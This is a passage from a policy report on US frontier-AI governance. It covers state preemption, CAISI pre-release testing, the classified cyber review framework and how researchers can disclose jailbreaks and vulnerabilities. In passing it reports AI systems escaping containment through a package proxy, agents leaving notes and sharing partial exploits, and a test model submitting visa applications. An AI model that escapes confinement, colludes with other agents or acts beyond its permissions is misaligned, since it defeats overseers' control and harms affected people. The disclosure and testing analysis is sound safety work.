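| Conflict preemption only | State by 9 a.m. Tuesday; Commerce by 9 a.m. Thursday | Commerce by 9 a.m. Thursday; state within 15 days |

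Without a preemption clause, the developer is in the avocado growers' position, because it can obey both laws by reporting early. It could argue, as Honda did, that the state rule frustrates a deliberate federal choice, here to give engineers three days to investigate. To win, it would have to show that Congress meant to guarantee developers the full 72 hours, not just to set a deadline. A developer that skipped the state report while waiting for a ruling would risk state penalties.

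State and federal rules could directly conflict over secrecy. If a state required a developer to publish an unfixed jailbreak within 24 hours and a valid federal rule required the developer to keep it confidential, the developer could not obey both. The federal rule would normally override the state requirement, even if federal law set only a minimum standard, because a clause that preserves stricter state laws does not usually protect a state law that makes compliance with federal law impossible.

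A federal floor lets states set stricter deadlines, so it does little for a developer that wants a single deadline. If ten states each required a report within 24 hours of an intrusion, the developer would have to file ten reports while its engineers were still dealing with it. States could reduce the burden by accepting a copy of the federal form.

### The arguments over a single national rule

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also predates the FRONTIER Act and covers state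 AI laws generally, so it is of little use for estimating the value of displacing three laws on frontier safety.

CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Those counts don't measure how many of the laws contradict each other. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave an example of a contradiction at a panel on December 1: some laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use to do it. This is a good example, but section 9 would not resolve it, because it leaves states their age-verification and privacy laws. The frontier laws are better evidence for industry, because they already set different deadlines for similar incidents.

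Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, argued on the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct clashes to ordinary conflict preemption. If the federal law were strong enough, states would have less reason to add to it. But courts decide conflicts one case at a time, and companies would face uncertainty in the meantime. Butler's plan also depends on Congress passing a strong law, which he does not expect within a year. EPIC's objections to the executive order and the FTC statement are sound, but they concern who may preempt state law, not whether Congress should do so.

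On June 16, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove preemption from the June draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that technology companies would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court. That fear is reasonable for a phrase as broad as "specifically regulating the development," but less so for the three areas in section 9.

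Fiefia, who signed the letter, calls the states "laboratories of democracy." The best evidence for this is that the federal proposals borrow heavily from the state frontier laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites the law firm DLA Piper's view that the June draft appears to draw on all three. Fiefia also objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI," which is a stronger objection to a ban with no end date.

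Fiefia concedes that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and section 9 mostly covers those risks. States would largely keep the subjects he wants to leave to them, such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. His own Utah bill would be more likely to be preempted, because it required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. He plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

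A federal floor would suit Butler and the state legislators better than it would suit CCIA. It would also protect the public if Congress set weak duties or failed to update them, and the gap over jailbreak reports suggests this concern is realistic. The drawback is duplicate reporting, which matters less for companies with billions in revenue than for the small businesses that Schruers worries about, though the frontier laws mostly don't cover those businesses.

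### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Before the vote, Axios expected a Democratic House to prefer its own framework to Trahan's bipartisan bill. In June, the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission had said her draft could not be a basis for productive dialogue. The November outline brings her closer to her party. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them.

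If Trahan's bill, H.R. 9925, doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and she will have to reintroduce it in the new House. In September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could then veto the bill, as McQue (2026) points out in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump has asked for a single federal standard, and a federal floor, which states could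 exceed, would not give him one. He might still accept a floor in exchange for something else, but neither side has publicly proposed such a trade.

The elections also strengthened the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. More state laws would add to industry's complaint about a patchwork and give more legislators a law of their own to defend.

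## Testing models with the government before release

Congress has not passed any of these bills, so the federal government examines new models mostly by agreement with their developers. It does so through two overlapping arrangements. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has worked with individual labs since 2024, and the executive order of June 2, 2026 added a separate review led by national security agencies.

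### CAISI's agreements with the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first testing agreements with CAISI when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements cover most of the leading American labs, but not Meta.

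The developer gives CAISI access to a model before launch, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. If the model refuses most dangerous requests, testers learn little about what an attacker could do after getting past the refusals. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. CAISI shares information with the developer, which decides whether to change anything. CAISI can also continue testing after launch.

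A test of the stripped model measures its capabilities but not its safeguards. To test the safeguards, testers need the final configuration that customers will get. UK AISI did not have that configuration of GPT-5.5, so it could not check OpenAI's last round of fixes.

CAISI has no permanent legal standing, which makes it easy for an administration to redirect. Its previous director, Collin Burns, held the job for four days this spring. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, though he had given up his equity in the company to take the job. Having a former employee test his old company's rivals raises a reasonable concern, which agencies usually handle by keeping the official out of particular cases. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that officials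 later told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order. The pause makes it harder for outsiders to check whether CAISI judges different labs' models by the same standard.

### The June 2 order

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws as well as the new review. It gave agencies 60 days to design the review, which has four steps:

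1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
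4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the third step's 30 days back from a model's release to partners, though press accounts often describe the step as 30 days before public release. If a lab planned to give partners its model on October 1 and the public on November 1, the government could have it from September 1. Thirty days is a maximum, so a lab that offered three days would still be following the order. The order sets no passing score and does not specify what happens if the test results are alarming.

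The order specifies that these provisions do not authorize a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, but it does not limit officials' powers under other laws. Ten days later, Commerce used one of those laws to require a license for every foreign user of Fable 5. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court if officials ignored its terms.

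The choice of agencies also matters. CAISI tests models for biological and chemical dangers as well as cyber ones, while the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The order does not name CAISI, though it requires agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that an intelligence agency, the NSA, will decide which commercial models are covered, using criteria the public cannot comment on. A foreign developer may be reluctant to give the NSA an unreleased model, and the developer's government may object. But the NSA knows what hostile states can already do, and that knowledge is necessary for judging what a new model would add.

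### What is known about the August framework

On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official said the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified. Staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed the framework at the White House the next day, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

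The public account comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reports that attendees could not scan or photograph the document and have been working largely from memory. Their account is probably reliable on the main points but less so on exact wording.

| Subject | What sources have described | What remains unclear |
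|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed-source, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks | What "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean |
| Open-weight models | Excluded, with a statement that the framework does not restrict them after release | Whether a developer may submit one anyway |
| Timing | Up to 30 days, with a version close to launch-ready | What follows a bad result |
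| Reviewers | Officials from several agencies | Whom a developer should approach, and who sees the model |
| Security | High-security storage, detailed logs and limits on employees' access | Whose employees |
| Trusted partners | Early access to covered models | Who they are, and whether foreign governments qualify |

The definition of a covered model comes from Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). One source told Axios more bluntly that the government is in effect telling companies they will know when they are making a new frontier model. That may work for OpenAI or Anthropic, which talk to officials regularly, but it is little help to a company like Cedar, the hypothetical small lab whose model breaks into networks about as well as the largest lab's.

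The limit on employees' access is also ambiguous. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes it to mean that a company would have to limit its own staff's use of the model during the review. That would significantly restrict how labs work. The limit could instead be a routine one on the government employees who handle the model, which would fit the order's requirement for protection against insider risk.

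The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because attackers could use detailed tests of offensive skill to improve their own systems. But it could publish the procedure, including the steps, deadlines and responsible offices, without revealing any test questions. On August 3, five Democratic senators asked how officials would classify models as risks, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal or fix a problem, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

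Critics who otherwise disagree about AI regulation dislike the secrecy. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that the public will not learn the reasoning behind any result. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Trahan, who wants far more federal oversight than Thierer does, argues that this oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned."

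### The hold on GPT-5.6

Before the framework existed, officials dealt with each lab separately. In late June the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, and the first release went to 20 partners.

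OpenAI complied, though it said this was not how it preferred to release models. According to The Information, Altman told staff that it was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that the restrictions ended after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives, and that the public launch followed on July 9.

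A White House official disputed that the government had given OpenAI a "green light," saying the company did not need one, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). That is probably correct legally. But Commerce had just forced Anthropic's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might bring the same order. Approving a product's customers one by one also resembles licensing, although a licensing office usually publishes its criteria and allows appeals.

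The government treated OpenAI better than Anthropic. It sent OpenAI a request before launch, but sent Anthropic an order three days after launch. Twenty of OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 during the hold, whereas for more than two weeks nobody could use Fable 5. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and Forlini mentions no restriction on it.

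Some of this difference has an innocent explanation. Delaying a launch is easier than withdrawing a product, and by late June officials had seen how much disruption an abrupt order caused. They may also have found real differences between the models, though they have published no results showing any.

The policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." Only two cases are well documented, and one involved a model already on sale, so "regularly" is a strong word, but ARI is right that the criteria are unspecified. Even David Sacks, who defended the order against Anthropic, warned in June that restricting access to the best American models could undercut President Trump's own AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight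 divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

The August framework does not seem to have put the labs on an equal footing, though it could have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent joint comments. Politico reported that the White House accepted one of their requests, which was to let developers keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but they normally let everyone else comment too.

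A related worry among smaller labs and makers of open-weight models is that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved." Customers could also come to prefer open-weight models, since their developers avoid the review. Excluding open-weight models leaves out the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. A voluntary scheme was unlikely to reach them anyway, because it depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces," as a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese developers do not care about that.

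### Models that nobody has submitted

A review just before release also misses what happens inside a company before then. The America First Policy Institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole." It gives the example of a hypothetical Mythos 5.5, stronger than the model under export controls. Anthropic's foreign employees could have used Mythos 5.5 freely because the government knew little about it. The institute wants the rules to apply to any system that scores at or above a developer's state-of-the-art level on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development.

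An unreleased OpenAI model was partly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July, so the problem is not limited to foreign employees. A government review in the last month before launch would have come too late. Yet Axios' sources say the framework contains no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release. The government may therefore start testing a model without knowing that the model has already broken into somebody's systems.

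Reporting could also improve the tests. In an earlier evaluation, OpenAI's agents left one another notes and shared partial exploits. Testers who knew this could check for the same behavior under controlled conditions.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, after a summer of such incidents, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It includes internal and external reviews of the companies' work, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Trump has called it "morally binding." A company that breaks it may be embarrassed or lose favor with the administration, but these consequences matter most to companies that need the government's goodwill.

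On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal dealings with AI companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

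The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, so the 120 days end on February 12, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the force's leaders divided the work. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord. The president's science advisers will write a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. Michael will build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. According to a White House account, attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

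That week the leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification." They had already dealt with one case, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. But no general federal rule sets a deadline for such notices, so a lab cannot know when its notice is late. Michael's system could set a deadline, and it would also cover jailbreaks, which the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves out.

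Michael is an awkward choice to run it. He wrote the March memorandum that treated Anthropic's conduct in the press as a security risk, and the Pentagon is still in court with the company. Anthropic would be reporting its worst failures to an official on the other side of that dispute. A civilian office with no contract to negotiate would be better placed to receive those reports.

The Justice Department has since formed its own task force, announced on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, and develop guidance on judging companies' compliance measures. The task force could make prosecutions more consistent. It also gives labs a reason to ask, before reporting anything to Michael, whether prosecutors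 will be able to read it.

### Proposals for mandatory evaluation

A president acting alone probably cannot require pre-release testing. Ball and Frazier considered the most plausible legal basis to be the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defense. The act allows officials to gather information about the industrial base, including by inspecting companies' books and property, but Ball and Frazier thought none of its powers clearly covers making a company hand over a model for vetting. They proposed instead that labs voluntarily let CAISI test a model two or three weeks before its general release. They argued that labs might agree in order to avoid being blamed for attacks after skipping the test, but conceded that whether labs would agree was the plan's biggest uncertainty.

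Congress could make testing before release mandatory. The blueprint that OpenAI published in June would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI had not finished by a deadline. Anthropic's framework is stricter. Its testing regime is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, and the government could stop or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

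ARI would have government examiners test the models and inspect the safety practices of any developer that has begun a training run of at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would check whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework meets federal standards. Examiners would also supervise the companies continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Licensed private assessors could take over part of the checking once Commerce or another designated department certified that there were enough good ones. The government would always conduct some of the examinations itself and make the final judgment on whether a framework was adequate. ARI's plan covers models that a developer uses only internally, so it would close most of the undisclosed-models loophole.

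The main advantage of mandatory testing is that a reckless lab cannot opt out. Mandatory testing would also make equal treatment easier to enforce, since a statute can give every developer the same deadline and the same right to see its results. Labs that want to avoid such a law have a reason to cooperate voluntarily, and voluntary cooperation has worked fairly well so far with the largest companies. It may stop working if a company is short of money and close to a launch, which is when a test would be most useful.

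### Deadlines and CAISI's capacity

OpenAI's deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but it also makes the strength of the test depend on how many models CAISI can handle. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point in its markup of the blueprint and concludes that CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The voluntary process has a similar weakness, because a lab may release its model after 30 days even if the government has not finished.

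CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If the work began in 2024, it averaged about two a month. The announcement of the May agreements does not state CAISI's staff size or budget, and evaluations can vary widely in depth. The total is therefore weak evidence that CAISI could examine every new frontier model thoroughly and on time.

Average capacity is also the wrong measure when releases come in clusters. Suppose CAISI had three teams, each of which needed four weeks to test a model. Together they could test 39 models a year, nearly twice the number needed for 20 submissions. But if five labs submitted models on the same day, two of the models would wait four weeks for a team. With a 30-day deadline, their developers could release them after two days of testing. Such a cluster is plausible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models with notable cyber capabilities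 in the six weeks after June 9, and GPT-5.6 alone was a family of three.

A fixed deadline can also reward stalling. A developer that expected a poor result could send incomplete documents or a version that kept crashing, and let the time run out. Congress could prevent this by starting the testing period only when CAISI had a working model in its launch configuration, a second version without safeguards, and the information needed to test both.

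If developers instead had to wait for CAISI to finish testing before any release, a shortage of testers would hold up harmless products, and an official who disliked a company could block its models by doing nothing. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Congress should take that possibility seriously. If testing ran late, a compromise would let the developer release the model to vetted partners, but not to the public, for one more fixed period. To delay public release any longer, the government would then have to give a written reason and defend it before a judge.

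CAISI could also save time by screening models with a standard cyber test lasting a few days. The test would identify the models that needed a full evaluation, and developers could release the others without one. In the example above, if only three of the five models needed a full evaluation, each of those three would have a team within days.

To pay for extra staff, Congress could charge developers a fee for each test, as it charges drug companies to fund reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration, though CAISI would then depend partly on money from the companies it judged. Hiring private assessors is another option. ARI expects the volume of work eventually to exceed what the government can do alone, but the Institute for Security and Technology argues that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private market. The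 institute probably has the better case for the next few years, since ARI itself finds that no healthy market of assessors exists yet.

Even a well-staffed CAISI would miss things, as the government and other testers did with Fable 5 despite thousands of hours of work before its launch.

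## Reporting a vulnerability that a foreign state could exploit

Outside researchers will find some of the weaknesses that government testers miss. They may work for a university, a security firm, a customer or a rival lab. No federal law specifies where they should report a finding, so they have to decide for themselves, and the right choice depends first on what they have found.

### What kind of finding it is

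Only a model's developer can fix a safeguard bypass, such as a jailbreak, usually by retraining classifiers. If the same bypass works on several labs' models, each lab has to fix its own model. Nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but a report still gives likely victims time to strengthen their defenses.

Fixing a weakness that exposes model weights is the job of the developer's security staff, and often of the cloud company or equipment maker whose product has the flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, includes a sample report in which someone recovers the final layer of two older OpenAI models through the ordinary programming interface. The final layer is a small part of a model, and a developer can prevent this kind of extraction by limiting what the interface returns. But nobody can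 recall a full set of stolen weights, so as few people as possible should see a report of this kind of weakness until the developer has fixed it.

A containment flaw lets an AI agent escape the environment meant to confine it, and the developer may not control that environment. Moussouris writes that in the Hugging Face breach, only a vulnerable package proxy, a program that fetches software on a user's behalf, separated the model from the internet. A researcher who found such a flaw beforehand would need to tell the lab, whoever ran the test environment, and the maker of the proxy. Anthropic's own incidents took place in environments run by other organizations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since asked every outside tester of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

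The last kind is a flaw that a model finds in someone else's software, which the maintainer can fix through ordinary coordinated disclosure. The flaw needs to be reported to the lab only if the model should have refused to search for it.

One session can reveal flaws in both a model and other software. If a researcher jailbreaks a model and it finds an unknown flaw in hospital software, the researcher should separately report the jailbreak to the model's developer and the software flaw to the software's maker. A combined report would give each company dangerous information it does not need.

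Some apparent bypasses do not count as findings. According to a list Anthropic published, Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block ransomware, attacks on physical equipment such as power systems, and searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. They should allow debugging, fixing simple flaws and taking malware apart to study it. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it runs under, is out of scope because Anthropic publishes those instructions. Researchers should check a list like this before reporting, though most labs have not published one in such detail.

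### When it becomes a matter of national security

Almost any jailbreak could in principle help a foreign state. It matters for national security only if it gives that state something it lacks.

Anthropic's draft severity scale measures, among other factors, capability gain over the tools available on the day of the assessment. In its example, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero. A researcher therefore has to run the task through ordinary security tools and other public models, and record the date.

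This comparison can seriously mislead when a bypass works on several labs' models. Each lab could conclude that its own jailbreak adds nothing because its rivals' jailbroken models do the same thing, and all of them would then leave the vulnerability unfixed. The fair comparison is with what the other models do without the bypass. Anthropic's account of its June comparison does not specify whether the other models needed Amazon's rewording or answered a plain request, a distinction that affects what the result means.

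Who benefits from the jailbreak also matters. A jailbreak that only lets a novice do what any professional can is mainly a problem for the police, since a large intelligence service already employs professionals. A smaller state with few skilled hackers might still gain from it. The researcher can test whether the output would save an expert time, but only an agency such as the NSA is likely to know what a particular state can already do.

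The researcher should then consider which software is being targeted. Finding flaws in software that runs water plants, telephone networks or interbank payments is more worrying than finding them in a photo editor. CNAS would also check whether a jailbreak keeps working throughout long agentic tasks or only for a single exchange.

Researchers will rarely see direct signs that a state is using a technique. They may find it for sale or discussed on a forum, but the best evidence is in the developer's logs, so they should ask the developer to search them when reporting the vulnerability. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Neither group is a state, but both cases suggest that hostile groups are using these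 techniques.

A workable rule is to treat a bypass as a national security matter if it gives experts a real gain and either threatens essential services or there are signs that a state has used it. A weakness that would let someone copy a frontier model's weights should qualify automatically. If several labs share a weakness, more people need to hear about it.

### What the labs accept

Many companies have no door to knock on. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Most of those vendors are not frontier developers, but the frontier labs are uneven too. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training program MATS, and Gleave, who runs the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, described their channels in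 August 2026:

| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | HackerOne program for Fable 5, open to anyone | Unpaid; researcher must coordinate the timing of publication |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Paid program for accepted researchers | Nondisclosure agreement covers even fixed jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Paid program for accepted researchers | Nondisclosure agreement covers all prompts, outputs and findings |
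| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product | No way to describe a method; no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | No assurance of a reply |
| Meta | None in its disclosure program | Jailbreaks are out of scope |

After the June shutdown, Anthropic opened its cyber program on HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programs for other companies. The program explicitly lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other labs. Anthropic also said on June 30 that it was creating a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock. It promised to start putting preliminary protections in place against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity, and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. These are good commitments, but Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant.

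The contrast between Anthropic's two programs is odd, since a jailbreak that helps someone build a biological weapon is at least as dangerous as one that helps someone hack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the government had just shut down Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak and not a biological one. Secrecy is easier to defend for questions about weapons, where publishing a model's answer might itself cause harm. That risk justifies keeping the answers secret, but not hiding the existence of a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed.

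Researchers need somewhere else to report a vulnerability when a company does not respond, whatever the reason. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that companies may stay silent partly for fear of lawsuits, because a record that a company knew of a danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. A short-staffed safety team could also fail to reply, and an outsider could not tell the difference.

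Two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI, have suggested common principles for programs that receive reports of safeguard bypasses, according to Professional Security. American labs can adopt these principles but are not required to.

### Whom to tell first

In most cases the researcher should tell the developer first and nobody else, as in ordinary coordinated disclosure.

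Going to the government first makes sense if the developer has ignored earlier reports or if the researcher has evidence that a state is already using the technique. But officials cannot retrain a classifier themselves. They can restrict the model or press the developer to retrain the classifier, and in June they restricted the model before pressure on the developer had a fair chance to work.

If a finding passes the national security test, the researcher should tell the developer and the government on the same day, in the same words. Neither could then claim to have heard a different story, and the government could start checking whether a hostile state already had the technique. Officials might act before the developer has reproduced the problem. To reduce that risk, the report can state when the developer expects to respond, and officials can wait until then unless an attack is under way.

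A rival or investor reporting a vulnerability needs to take extra care, because a rival lab would profit if the government withdrew the model and an investor might be tempted to play the problem down. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it when Amazon's finding reached the White House. These interests don't make a finding false, and such companies often have the best testers. But they should declare their interest in writing, send evidence with the claim, and let someone independent reproduce the finding before anyone acts. They should also test their own models, or models they have invested in, for the same weakness.

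#### Which federal office

No federal office clearly has the job of receiving jailbreak reports. CNAS proposed in June that CAISI and the NSA set up a standing process to receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks and test them on other labs' models, but that remains a proposal. Emil Michael's planned warning system is for the labs themselves. A researcher can write to CAISI, which has the skills to reproduce a jailbreak but no duty to reply.

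The closest thing to an office that receives such reports is Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that President Trump's June 2 order called for. The White House announced it on July 14, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is in the Treasury Department and has support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* reports that it has begun accepting vulnerabilities from many industries.

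Gold Eagle is a sensible place to report a flaw that a model has found in widely used software, in addition to telling the maintainer. It is less clear whether Gold Eagle accepts jailbreaks, because the White House (2026) describes a system to "receive and patch cyber vulnerabilities," and a jailbreak has no patch that the clearinghouse could distribute. Anthropic has promised to participate, so its staff could ask whether it does.

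The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is the most practical place to report a jailbreak today. CISA sponsors it, though it is not a federal office. It accepts reports about any company's product, including anonymous reports, and has coordinated jailbreak reports before.

#### One lab or all of them

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked, with almost identical wording, on many companies' products. One of them affected eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. CERT/CC notified five developers on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published a general description on April 25. The first five developers had 50 days to respond before publication, but X had only 17. Microsoft's Copilot was also affected, but Microsoft is not on the published list of notified companies.

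The developers' response is hard to judge. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had provided statements and changed their services, but it lists a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. CERT/CC considered both jailbreaks to be of low severity on their own, so the other companies may have provided no statement partly because they were not alarmed. Coordination informed seven companies, more than most researchers could reach, but could not require them to respond.

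If the researchers had told only one lab, the others would probably not have heard. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has brokered an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind exchange such information, but it is unclear how much they use it. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argues that universal jailbreaks are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs." If only one of five labs fixes the flaw, a state may only need to switch to another lab's model.

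FLARE-AI is meant to make it easier to report a flaw in an AI system to several organizations at once. The researcher fills in one form, and the tool produces a machine-readable report and sends it to whichever labs, databases and coordinators the researcher selects. By default it keeps no copy. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by the project's lead author, argued for outside reporting of flaws. FLARE-AI builds on that paper by accepting every kind of flaw, whether or not it has harmed anyone. Its designers consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try the tool with real flaws they had found earlier. The designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

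Sending a working jailbreak to dozens of recipients would be reckless. A researcher with a national security finding could use a reporting tool to send them a short notice without the technique, and then give the technique only to labs whose models have the weakness.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse with more authority. It would grade each report, notify all affected labs and the relevant government bodies simultaneously, and pay the finder from a fund supplied by the labs. It could require consistent treatment, which a form cannot do. But it would also hold working jailbreaks that a foreign intelligence service would very much want to steal, and it would depend on money from the labs whose vulnerabilities it graded.

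### What the report should contain

Anthropic complained in June that the government had only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak. A phone call can warn an engineer to expect a written report but cannot replace it, because the call gives the engineer nothing to reproduce and each person who passes the message on may change it. Even the written paper did little good while hardly anyone outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government could read it.

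Existing forms ask for very different things. Among the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, the shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Researchers told them that long forms discourage reporting, while the labs wanted more detail. FLARE-AI compromises with six required fields and up to 30 in all. For a finding that a foreign state could exploit, a good report would contain:

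- the kind of finding, and the exact model, version and mode
- how the researcher reached the model, whether through an app, the programming interface or another company's product
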